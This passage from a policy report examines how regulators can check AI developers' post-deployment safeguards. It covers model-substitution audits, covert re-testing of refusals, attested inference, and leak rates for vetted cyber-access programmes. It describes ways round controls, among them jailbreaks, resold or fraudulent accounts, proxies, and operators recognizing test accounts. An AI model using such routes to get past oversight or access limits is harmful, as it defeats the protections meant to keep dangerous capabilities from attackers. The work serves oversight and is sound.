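An outsider can also check for changes without the company's help, by testing whether its answers still look as though they came from the same model. Gao and colleagues treat this as a statistical comparison of two samples. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from a reference copy of the model and from the company's API, the interface through which software sends it requests. For two answers *a* and *b*, let *k*(*a*, *b*) be the number of positions at which they have the same token. If *p* and *p*′ are two reference answers, and *q* and *q*′ are two answers from the API, the distance between the sources is

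*d* = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

where E means the average over many pairs. Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, and so do two API answers. If a reference answer and an API answer also agree at 12, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0, as it should be for the same model. If they agree at only 8, it is 12 + 12 − 16 = 8. To find out how large a distance could arise by chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recalculate it.

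In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the median chance of detecting a quantized or watermarked model was 77.4%, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the published model. Each audit cost less than $1. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed that they altered the models in ways that could change the answers.

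A difference could come from a deliberate saving or a bug, and the test doesn't show which. Some differences were large. Answers from Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from the original's about as much as answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, another company's model, did. Percy Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this connection, and the team has published its code so that others can repeat the audit.

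Testers can't obtain a reference copy of a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, but they can compare the API's current answers with an earlier sample from the same API. A regulator could collect that sample in the week of the red-team test and compare new answers with it every month. The method is sensitive enough to be useful for this. When Gao and colleagues trained a model further on computer code, using only 42 small updates, the test detected the change more than half the time, even though the prompts were encyclopedia text rather than code.

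Cai and colleagues, however, detected quantized copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time with the same method. For larger models, the test did no better than chance when the company replaced only 20% of the answers. Other methods did worse. A classifier trained to tell quantized models from originals scored about 50%, the same as guessing. Asking a model its name fails if the company instructs it to give a different one.

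Log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each token, are a stronger signal, but companies can withhold or falsify them. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method can reliably catch a company determined to cheat. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) likewise warns that methods relying only on a model's answers or style are often not robust.

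Newer tests address some of these weaknesses. Asking the same question ten times can reveal that someone is testing the API, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) and *API-TAIL* (2026) describe methods that need only one answer to each of many ordinary prompts. Both require a copy of the claimed model, which a regulator would have to get from the developer. *KBF* (2026) instead compares a reseller with the developer's official API, so it also works for closed models. A regulator could use it to check that a cloud company is serving the version that the red team tested, but not to check whether the developer has since changed that version.

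Tests also have to separate harmless changes from important ones. In one experiment in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), the audit flagged a different model in 78% of trials, a change in reasoning effort in 61%, and a small change in temperature, which sets how random the answers are, in only 8%. Flagging a change in reasoning effort is a false alarm for a customer who wants to know whether the company has swapped the model, but it is useful to a regulator because FAR.AI found that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak.

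### Repeating safeguard tests from ordinary accounts

Comparing ordinary answers would not detect the change in the opening example. A classifier that screens for weapons requests hardly ever acts on a prompt about encyclopedia articles, so the developer could switch it off without affecting the sample. The regulator also has to send requests that the classifier should block.

The regulator's contractor could open accounts the way customers do, with ordinary names and payment methods. Each week it would send 200 harmful requests, drawn at random from a larger private set and mixed with everyday questions, at different times and from different places. It would count how many of the harmful requests the model answered and compare that with the count from the week of the red-team test.

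Suppose the system originally answered 2% of these requests, or about 4 in 200, and the regulator investigates whenever it answers 10 or more. If nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.7% a week. If the system now answers 10% of the requests, the test will almost certainly detect the change in the first week. If it answers only 4%, the chance of detecting the change that week is about 28%. Over a year of weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in three, so the regulator should test a second sample before making an accusation.

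The count is a block rate, so it can be used only as a warning that the old evasion time may no longer hold. The contractor can also retry jailbreaks that the red team found and the developer claims to have fixed, to check directly whether the fixes still work after later updates.

The developer will ban some of the test accounts, which is useful because the uplift model counts the hours that attackers lose to bans. The accounts must not look like test accounts, because a developer could learn to recognize them if they all paid with the same government card or asked about nerve agents in the same well-formed sentences. The regulator would also need legal permission for contractors to break the terms of service and a way to vouch for them if the developer reports them to the police.

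The table compares what each method would notice.

| What happens after the red-team test | Attestation | Comparing answers with an earlier sample | Repeated safeguard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer switches to another model | Notices | Usually notices | Notice only if refusals change |
| It sends a small share of requests to another model | Notices if every answer carries a proof | Often misses it | Often miss it |
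| It loosens a classifier's threshold | Notices if the measurement covers the settings | Misses it | Notice a large change |
| Approved software treats test accounts differently | Misses it unless someone reads the code | Misses it if the software recognizes the account | Miss it if the software recognizes the account |
| Attackers find a new jailbreak | Misses it | Misses it | Miss it unless the testers try it too |

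The outside tests can be run now without the developer's cooperation, but they only give grounds for suspicion. To find out what changed, the regulator needs the developer's records and auditors who can inspect its change logs.

### How close attested inference is to use

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI systems at the time of inference, meaning while they answer requests. Fifteen were deployable, two near-term and two in need of research, and one was speculative. "Deployable" means that at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially, not that it would withstand a company that cheats. The ratings most relevant to safeguards are these:

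| Mechanism | Rating | Offered by the four providers surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering a model's answers | Deployable | All four, in four different designs |
| Signing tool calls and reasoning steps | Deployable | Anthropic and Google |
| Reporting test results | Deployable as plain reports; signed results need research | Amazon, OpenAI and Google, unsigned |
| Attested inference in a TEE | Near-term (2–3 years) | None through its model API |
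| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Needs research (5–10 years) | None |
| A signed certificate for every answer | Needs research (5–10 years) | None |

The evidence came from the documentation of four providers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, as of May 22, 2026. Google rented out confidential computing and attestation but did not offer them for requests to its Gemini models. Amazon likewise sold trusted execution environments (TEEs) but did not connect them to its model service. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no attested inference, although Anthropic had published a technical report on it in June 2025. A regulator could not have requested an attestation through any of the four providers' standard APIs.

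Apple is a partial exception, because its Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple's own devices, runs software that outsiders can inspect. Schnabl and colleagues compare their design to it. A large company can therefore run such a system for the public, but Apple had strong reasons to do so because it markets its products on privacy. A developer of advanced models would gain less from proving that its safeguards haven't changed.

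Ansari rates attested inference as near-term because the hardware exists and companies only need to decide to build it into their products, which a law could require. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a companion survey from April, gives TEEs on AI chips the lower rating of "requires R&D" for uses where regulators would rely on them. The two ratings are compatible because evidence in an enforcement case needs more protection against the system's own operator than a feature meant to reassure customers. A regulator planning to fine companies over mismatched hashes should expect to wait for that R&D.

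The ratings are also one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20, agreed with five and was more cautious on the other two, including the one for signing tool calls.

Ansari also rated the mechanisms against twelve kinds of opponent, combining three levels of resources with four roles. One role is the deployer, who runs the model for others. Against a deployer with the resources of a state, 17 of the 20 mechanisms were inadequate, and the other three (attested inference, signed tool calls and rate limits) gave only partial protection. A state can run a model on its own servers, out of reach of a commercial platform's filters and logs, and it might be able to compromise the keys that sign attestations.

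For a regulator checking companies under its own law, the result for a mid-level deployer matters more. Only attested inference and signed tool calls were rated adequate at that level, and the rating for attested inference assumes that companies have built it into their products. It's unclear where a large AI developer belongs on Ansari's scale. The developer has far fewer means of coercion than a state, but it may own its data centres, employ specialists in breaking hardware, and have physical access to every chip used to check it. A regulator could reduce the advantage of physical access by having some of the attested chips run in data centres that the developer doesn't control.

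## Checking who has access

Developers loosen their safeguards for customers they trust, so an evasion time that a red team measured on an ordinary account may not apply to those customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage hacking challenges, five times each. The safeguards for ordinary customers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The safeguards for customers approved for defensive work blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. The safeguards for approved penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, blocked none, and the model succeeded in 34 attempts.

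Anyone who gets hold of a penetration tester's account doesn't need to find a jailbreak. Anthropic ran the test itself, and ten challenges are a small sample, but the gap between 0 and 34 successes is too wide to be chance. A regulator needs a separate leak rate for each level of access, because a leaked tester's account adds much more risk than a leaked defensive account.

### What each restriction claims

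Developers limit access in six main ways:

| Restriction | What the developer claims | Usual way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Geographic block | Nobody uses the model from a listed country | A proxy, which relays the connection through another country |
| Identity check | The account belongs to the person or company named | False or borrowed documents |
| Vetted-user programme | The user has a legitimate need and keeps the account secure | An invented business, or a dishonest employee of a real one |
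| Tiered models | Only users with the highest approval reach the riskiest abilities | Approval for one purpose, use for another |
| Rate limit | No user gets more than a set amount of use | Several accounts |
| Ban | A user whom the developer has excluded does not return | A new account |

A developer can enforce a restriction only if it knows the fact the restriction depends on. The US order of June 2026 depended on users' nationality, which Anthropic could not check in real time. A geographic block would not have helped, because an internet address shows only roughly where a connection comes from, so a French engineer working in Texas looks the same as her American colleague. Business customers make the problem harder, because the developer may have checked the company without knowing who its employees are. Even the identity check that Anthropic now uses for its security programme accepts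 a driver's licence, which usually doesn't state the holder's nationality.

The government later approved organizations instead of individuals, clearing more than 100 companies and institutions to use Mythos 5, according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026). An auditor can compare a list like that with the developer's customer records. The list also has to name the model version, because access can differ between versions. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the security company Dragos and the network company Cisco, kept access to the older preview version of Mythos after the order. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access.

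### What the vetted programmes publish

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 by giving roughly 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, from over 15 countries. Each had to meet security requirements that the announcement did not specify. Anthropic also declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Outsiders therefore knew the programme's size but could not check who the new members were or what security requirements they had to meet.

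On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which has published criteria. The following come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a guide for applicants:

| Tier | Who can apply | Evidence besides proof of identity | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | A description of their security work | No default limit | Two days |
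| Red Team Access | Organizations with teams that attack systems with permission | For example, an industry accreditation, staff certificates or a redacted test report | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organizations that test critical systems such as power grids | Authority to test those systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

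Many of these criteria are specific enough for an outsider to check. An auditor could pick an approved testing firm and look for its accreditation in the public register. Other conditions rest on the applicant's attestation, such as using multi-factor login and, in the upper two tiers, running background checks. Anthropic's software enforces a few of the rules. If an organization exceeds its number of approved users in an upper tier, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

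The new criteria also don't cover Glasswing members' access to the models they already use. These members move to Specialized Access, the tier with the fewest blocks, without a new approval. Many of the most trusted users were therefore approved under the unpublished requirements from the spring.

OpenAI's equivalent started as Trusted Access for Cyber and now belongs to a product line called Daybreak. In April 2026 the company said it would expand the program from a limited group to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*). By September 3, thousands of people in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using it, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). One tier, Daybreak Blue, covers common defensive work, and the other, Daybreak Red, gives organizations access to specialized hacking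 models, the most advanced of which requires further approval.

OpenAI evaluates applicants on factors such as identity, risk, intended use and their ability to strengthen broader cybersecurity. Unlike Anthropic's guide, OpenAI's sets no minimum evidence requirement, so two reviewers could decide differently about the same applicant and an outsider would have no standard for judging which was wrong. Neither guide gives the number of applicants rejected, how often the company has withdrawn access or how many approved users turned out to be impostors.

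### Failures that have become public

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described the largest known failure of access restrictions at an AI company. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but it accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

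The companies bought access to Claude from commercial proxy services that resell it in bulk. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests to hide it. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Some accounts reached Claude through Anthropic's own interface and others through cloud companies.

The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which suggests that a limit on each account would have done little. Anthropic has since tightened checks on educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, the routes that fraudsters used most. The fraud through security research programmes is a warning for vetted access, since a programme that loosens safeguards for researchers gives impostors a reason to pose as researchers.

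The evidence comes mainly from Anthropic, which supports export controls on China and used the case to argue for them. The three companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. Just Security notes that OpenAI separately told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. That fits Anthropic's account, though OpenAI also competes with the accused companies. Anthropic explained how it identified the companies, for example by matching request metadata with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but an outsider would need the logs to check this.

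The Mythos case was smaller but involved a model that Anthropic had called too dangerous for general release. On April 21, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since April 7, the day Anthropic announced it. They used it regularly, though not for cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they got in with the credentials of a forum member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

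Other outlets' stories all relied on Bloomberg's reporting. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems, and said it had seen no sign that the access had spread further. If the report is right, the leak lasted up to two weeks and didn't involve any of the roughly 50 approved partners. A tester who sent Anthropic fake applications that month might have found a leak rate of zero.

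### Estimating the leak rate

A leak rate depends on failed attempts as well as successful ones:

*L* = people meant to be kept out who get access ÷ people meant to be kept out who try

A regulator can't calculate this fraction from the 24,000 fraudulent accounts, because that figure counts accounts rather than people, it includes only the accounts Anthropic detected, and nobody knows how many other people tried and failed. The regulator can estimate the fraction by testing the restrictions directly, buying access on resale markets and examining the developer's files.

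A regulator can test access checks directly by having a contractor apply under false pretences. The contractor invents applicants who put in different amounts of effort, such as a person with a false name, a new company with a website, and a testing firm that has existed for over a year and can show staff certificates. It submits many applications of each type and counts the approvals. If 3 of 60 applications are approved, the estimated leak rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%, so the estimated risk is uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

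If 30 of 600 invented applicants were approved, the 95% confidence interval for the approval rate would narrow to about 3–7%. But 600 applicants would stand out in a programme with 200 members, so this method suits mass-market identity checks better than small vetted programmes. If none of 60 applicants gets in, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on the approval rate.

Someone who doesn't want to invent an identity can buy access on resale markets. To find out what this costs, the contractor buys accounts and keys, checks which of them work, and records the price and level of access. The number of advertisements is weak evidence of how much access is for sale, because sellers may advertise accounts that don't exist or list the same one several times.

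The contractor can also use the purchases to estimate how many fraudulent accounts the developer misses. Suppose the contractor buys 50 working accounts and asks the developer which ones it had already flagged. If it had flagged 40, it detects about 80% of such accounts, and a count of 24,000 detected accounts would imply about 30,000 in total. If it had flagged only 10, the total would be about 120,000. This assumes that the accounts for sale are typical of all fraudulent accounts, which may be wrong if the most careful groups never sell theirs.

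The third method is to sample vetting files. An auditor draws approved applications at random and checks the evidence again with its original source, for instance by phoning the client named in a test report. This gives the share of approved users who are impostors, which is easy to mistake for the leak rate, the share of impostors who are approved. Suppose a programme has 2,000 approved users and the audit suggests that 1% of them, or 20, are impostors. If the developer turned away another 180 impostors, the leak rate is 20 out of 200, or 10%. If it turned away only 20, the leak rate is 50%. Auditors therefore also need the rejected applications and a way to tell impostors from honest applicants with poor paperwork.

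An attacker can try several routes, so the regulator has to combine their leak rates. Suppose 4% of attackers could get through the application, 10% could buy an account and 3% could use a stolen login. If these chances are independent, the combined leak rate is

*L* = 1 − (1 − 0.04)(1 − 0.10)(1 − 0.03) ≈ 16%

The chances of getting in by each route are probably not independent, because someone who is good at forging documents is probably also good at finding stolen accounts. If the same people succeed by every route, the combined rate is 10%, and if no two routes admit the same person, it is 17%. A cautious regulator can add the rates.

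### What banks' identity checks can teach

Banks have had to identify their customers for decades. US law requires them to have a written programme for this and to arrange independent tests of their anti-money-laundering controls. Government examiners also sample customer files. Such audits find missing documents and skipped steps but are less likely to find a good forgery, because a successful impostor's file looks complete.

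Covert tests can find failures in identity checks that don't appear in a firm's records. For their 2014 book *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms around the world that set up companies for clients. Under international standards, such firms should identify their customers much as banks do. Nearly half of the replies did not request proper proof of identity, and about a fifth requested none at all. The researchers stopped before completing a purchase, so these shares describe the firms' first response and may overstate how many would have set up a company without proper proof. Banks also generally face closer supervision than these firms. But the experiment shows that outsiders can measure compliance with identity rules on a large scale without access to anyone's files.

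Bank-style checks would need changes to work for AI services. Ansari reviews proposals that cloud companies should identify customers who rent computing power to train AI models. Those customers are few, large and easy to identify, while a service that runs a model for users handles huge numbers of small requests, often sent by software. A bank also tends to know whose money passes through an account, whereas an AI developer with a business customer may see only that requests come from that business, even if thousands of other people typed them.

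### The ban evaluation

Clymer and colleagues use a separate "ban evaluation" to measure how many hours bans add to the evasion time. In their hypothetical system, a user who keeps making suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning and then a ban, and the developer reports the worst cases to the police. Identity checks are meant to make it hard for a banned user to open a new account.

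A second red team does nothing but look for ways past those identity checks, with the same kind of pay and incentives as the main team. The time its members need for a new account is the cost of one ban, which gives:

evasion time = hours spent finding and using jailbreaks + number of bans × hours per new account

Suppose a red teamer needs 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak and would have received 12 bans on the way. The result depends almost entirely on what a new account costs (the figures are invented):

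| How the attacker replaces the account | Time per ban | Total evasion time |
|---|---|---|
| Signs up with a new email address | 30 minutes | 46 hours |
| Gets past a photo ID and selfie check | 15 hours | 220 hours |
| Buys an account from a reseller | 10 minutes | 42 hours |

In the worked example of 200 novices, an evasion time of 220 hours would stop everyone except the 20 most patient. The strict identity check takes that long to evade only if accounts are not for sale. At $100 each, 12 accounts would cost $1,200, which is within a novice's budget of up to $30,000. The regulator should therefore use the evasion time for the cheapest route, and resale prices help it find that route.

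Contractors can't legally buy stolen passports or bribe a bank clerk, so Clymer and colleagues have experts adjust the result for illegal methods. The result therefore relies on expert judgement for the methods that matter most, because someone planning mass murder is unlikely to be deterred by laws against identity fraud. Covert testers with a government's authority could try methods that a company's contractors can't, which would leave less to judgement.

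Clymer and colleagues also expect a single ban evaluation to be enough for each set of identity checks, and suggest that existing studies might already contain the answer. That seems optimistic, because the price of a stolen account can fall while the checks stay the same. The regulator should therefore repeat at least the market part of the test regularly. Waiting time also needs careful treatment, since a two-day identity check hardly slows an attacker who applied for ten accounts in advance or can do other work while he waits.

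### Privacy, resellers and stolen credentials

Identity checks reduce applicants' privacy. Individuals who apply to Anthropic's programme need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Everyone in the programme, except some organizations, must also let Anthropic retain their data. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy far more directly than monitoring training runs, and that the law on it is underdeveloped. Some honest researchers will refuse identity checks, and others have no suitable documents.

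Developers can limit the loss of privacy from identity checks by checking only the people who want the riskiest abilities. Ordinary customers can still use Claude to review code or fix known flaws without joining the verification programme, though Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its general models block most other security work. An outside service can also confirm a person's identity without giving the developer a copy of the passport. Clymer and colleagues mention the US government's login.gov as one option. The regulator needs even less personal information, because auditors can inspect a few hundred files on site and report only the leak rate. These measures don't remove the loss of privacy entirely, since somebody still has to hold the documents.

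When customers get a model through a cloud company or reseller, the developer may never deal with the person who uses it. The distillation networks took advantage of this. Anthropic now requires cloud customers who want looser safeguards to link their cloud account to a verified Anthropic account and prove that they administer it. A firm that wants to use this access for clients needs a separate approval for each service or product. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let the client prompt the model directly.

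OpenAI forbids its ordinary Daybreak customers to resell access or pass it on. Selected partners may use their access to serve clients, but OpenAI says that access stays with the partner. A reseller can break these contractual rules. A tester can check whether one has by buying its product and trying to reach the underlying model. The rules don't protect the ordinary models, so tests under false pretences should also cover cloud platforms, with a separate leak rate for each platform.

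Vetting doesn't stop someone who steals an approved user's credentials. To reduce this risk, OpenAI is turning to physical security keys, which users tap against a phone or plug into a laptop. FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, reports that individual members of the trusted-access programme must use such a key from September 1 or lose their special access. According to SecurityBrief, attackers can't copy or remotely extract the credentials stored on a key, as they can with a password. Anthropic already asks for phishing-resistant login methods in its upper two tiers and will extend this to Defense Access on December 15, 2026.

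Security keys would not have prevented the Mythos leak if the contractor's employee let the others in on purpose, which is unclear from the reports. Large programmes will include some people who do this. If the roughly 200 Glasswing organizations each filled their 25 places in Specialized Access, 5,000 people would have the loosest safeguards. If one in 1,000 of them shared that access each year, there would be five leaks a year, though not necessarily to anyone dangerous.

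The developer can limit the damage by noticing unauthorized access quickly. Anthropic retains data, which allows it to look for misuse, and OpenAI accepts requests to its most specialized hacking model only from approved internet addresses. A regulator could test these measures by arranging for a willing employee of an approved organization to hand over access to an outside tester, who would then use the model as an intruder might. The regulator would count the days until the developer cuts the tester off. An attacker who needs months of help gains little from an account that lasts a day, but the forum members reportedly had access to Mythos for two weeks.

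## Counting users and usage

A leak rate is a share, so a risk model also needs the number of people it applies to. In the uplift model, this number feeds into the experts' estimate of *a*, the number of attempts a year. Developers' usage figures might replace some of the guesswork, but they can count accounts, active users, business customers, requests or tokens, and each count suits a different calculation.

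| Count | Use in a risk model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | A rough check on other figures | Includes duplicate and abandoned accounts, and leaves out people who don't sign in |
| Weekly or monthly active users | How many people could misuse the model | Depends on the period and on what counts as active |
| Business customers | How many organizations build on the model | One customer may serve a million people |
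| Requests | How often the safeguards have to work | Software can send thousands unattended |
| Tokens | How much work the model does | One long programming job can outweigh thousands of chats |

The uplift model needs a count of people rather than messages, because an attacker makes one attempt however many messages it takes. It also covers a whole year, so the ideal count is the number of different people who used the AI model in that year. Companies usually announce weekly or monthly figures, which can differ a lot from each other. If 100 million people use a chatbot every day and another 60 million each use it on one random day a month, it has 160 million monthly users but about 114 million weekly users.

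Request counts are more useful than user counts for harms that need only one bad answer. If a system receives 1 billion requests a day, 1 in 100,000 is harmful and the safeguards stop 98% of those, it answers about 200 harmful requests a day. Safeguard effectiveness enters this calculation directly, unlike in the uplift model.

### From users to attackers

The simplest way to turn users into attempts is to assume a rate of malicious users:

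*a* = *N* × *m* × *k*

*N* is the number of users in millions, *m* the number of malicious users per million, and *k* the number of attempts each malicious user makes in a year. As an invented example, suppose a company has between 400 and 600 million users, each malicious user makes one attempt a year, and experts put *m* between 0.02 and 2. The estimate then runs from 8 to 1,200 attempts a year. If an auditor established that the company had exactly 500 million users, the range would narrow only to 10 to 1,000, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from *m*.

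Auditors can't easily measure *m* either. By the rule of three, they would have to review 3 million randomly chosen accounts and find no malicious user to show that the rate is probably below one per million. They would also have to recognize malicious intent in conversations that a careful attacker would disguise. The developer's count of banned accounts is no substitute, because it rises when detection improves even if the number of attackers stays the same.

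Applying the same rate to every company also counts some attackers more than once, because many people use several AI systems. Three companies with 400 million users each may have only 600 million different users in total. At one attacker per million users, adding the companies' estimates gives 1,200 attackers when there are only 600. A regulator could instead estimate the total number of attackers in the world and divide it among the companies. In the worked example, a company that attracts 60% of attackers would face 120 of the 200 attempts.

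A company's share of attackers may not match its share of users, since determined attackers may not choose the most popular model. A regulator should therefore try several ways of estimating how attackers are divided among companies, and not treat an accurate user count as an accurate count of attackers. The user count matters more for harms that don't depend on a few malicious users, such as wrong medical advice, which any user could receive.

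### What "collective" covers

According to a July 2026 report, ChatGPT had nearly 1 billion weekly users. In late September, OpenAI referred to "our collective 1.2B weekly users". That looks like growth of at least 20% in about two months, but it is unclear from the wording whether the two figures count the same thing.

"Collective" might mean everyone who uses any OpenAI product, including its coding tool Codex. It might also include people who use other companies' products built on OpenAI's models, or it might mean only ChatGPT users. If it covers several products, OpenAI could have counted each person once or added up the products' totals. For example, suppose ChatGPT has 1 billion users and a second product has 200 million, of whom 150 million also use ChatGPT. Adding the totals gives 1.2 billion, but only 1.05 billion people use at least one of the products.

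An error of 20% is small compared with the uncertainty about *m*, but it matters more when a regulator compares two companies that define users differently, or when a legal duty starts at a fixed number.

### How the Digital Services Act counts users

The closest legal precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines. The European Commission directly supervises services that reach at least 10% of the EU population each month, and these services have extra duties such as assessing their risks and paying for independent audits (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). The threshold is currently 45 million monthly active recipients, which companies average over six months. Platforms must publish their figure at least once every six months, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the same rule applies to search engines.

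An active recipient of a platform is someone who asks it to host information or is exposed to information that it hosts. For a search engine, the person must have submitted a query and seen results. Neither definition requires an account or a purchase. In *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, Garot quotes a ruling by the EU's General Court that a platform can't leave out people because they use its app, have refused cookies or haven't registered. Companies should avoid counting the same person twice, but they may not track people to do so. They should also leave out bots where possible, and may exclude accidental visits. The court noted that the minimum time for a visit to count could range from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service.

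Companies choose their own counting method within these limits. The Commission's 2023 guidance encouraged them to describe their method, according to Allen & Overy's *The European Commission publishes guidance on DSA*, but most had no obligation to do so. The Commission and national authorities can demand an updated figure and an explanation of how the company calculated it, and they don't have to accept the result. When the Commission decides whether to designate a service as large enough for the extra duties, it can use the company's published figure, information it has requested, or any other information available to it.

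### Disputes over the count

The online fashion shop Zalando challenged its designation. It sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and only the other sellers' part counts as an online platform under the DSA. More than 83 million people used the site each month, but Zalando argued that only about 30 million counted, based on the other sellers' share of sales. However, both kinds of goods often appeared on the same product page, and Zalando couldn't show which visitors had seen other sellers' information. The General Court therefore let the Commission count everyone (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal*, 2025).

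Stripchat, a pornography site, instead disputed how its users were counted. According to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026), the company removed duplicates from people using several devices, then subtracted 49% for people who left after viewing one page, and got about 31 million. The Commission objected that the count of unique visitors already left out most of these brief visits, so the company was subtracting them twice. Without the second subtraction, the figure was about 62 million. In 2024 the company recalculated the figure for the same months and got 37 million, but on October 14, 2026, the court ruled that a later correction could not undo the designation. It also rejected Google Trends as a check, because it covers only Google searches and misses people who go straight to a site.

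In both cases the company's figure was below 45 million and the Commission's was above it. The court decided that the Commission was entitled to use its figures, but they may not be the best estimates of how many people visited. Garot points out that the court tolerates overestimates because all that matters for a threshold is whether the true number is above it. Overestimates matter more in a risk model. If attempts rise in proportion to users, counting 62 million people when there were 37 million raises the estimated risk by about 68%.

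A separate dispute concerned the fee that large services pay for their supervision, which is proportional to their user numbers. The Commission calculated it with estimates from SensorTower and Similarweb, two firms that measure the use of apps and websites, because, it said, companies used different methods to count users and some kept theirs confidential. TikTok and Meta sued. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court accepted the use of outside estimates, partly because the fee depends on each service's size relative to the others. But it annulled the fee decision because the Commission had set out its method in an annex to each decision instead of in a delegated act, a form of EU legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can block.

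The same reasoning could apply to a standardized risk model. Estimates from one outside firm may be good enough to rank companies even if they are all 30% too low, but an estimate of total harm based on them would include the full error. A regulator should also set its counting method in law before it uses the results against anyone.

Zalando has appealed to the Court of Justice, as has Amazon, which also lost a challenge to its designation. Garot reports that the Commission has appealed against the TikTok and Meta rulings, which gave it a year to adopt a proper method. According to Legal 500, the Commission had still not adopted one for designations by the time of the Stripchat ruling.

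### ChatGPT's search function

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first chatbot with this status. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Peers's list of companies that have challenged their designation, updated on October 18, doesn't include OpenAI. The Commission could withdraw the designation if ChatGPT's search function stayed below 45 million monthly users for a year (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*).

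OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of about 185.6 million monthly recipients in the EU for the six months to September 30, 2026, up from 159.1 million for the six months to March. Earlier growth was much faster. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reports 11.2 million as of October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025. By October 2025 the published figure was 120.4 million, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*.

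The figure is published every six months and nearly tripled from one count to the next, so a risk model that used the March 2025 value until the next update would have been badly out of date. The Commission then took another ten months to designate ChatGPT, and the extra duties start more than a year after the figure passed the threshold.

The 185.6 million figure also covers only part of ChatGPT use. The Commission calls ChatGPT a hybrid service because it only sometimes searches the web before answering. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe the search users as only part of the chatbot's EU users. They argue that OpenAI may also have to assess the risks of the chat function, as a "related system". Someone who asks for help with a weapon may never trigger a search, so the count leaves out many of the conversations relevant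 to a misuse model.

OpenAI warns that its figure for EU search users "should not be relied upon or used for other purposes". It can't be used to confirm the weekly figure of 1.2 billion, because the two differ in region, period and function, but their growth rates are still worth comparing. EU search users rose by about 17% from one six-month period to the next, while the weekly figure apparently rose by 20% or more in two months. Part of the weekly figure's rise may therefore reflect a wider definition. The growth rates could also differ because a six-month average smooths out sudden growth, or because use is growing faster outside the EU.

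### Business users and end-users in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses reach to decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk and so have additional duties. The Commission can designate a model below the Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, and Annex XIII lists the criteria for this decision. Most concern the model itself, such as its size, training data and test results, but two concern its users:

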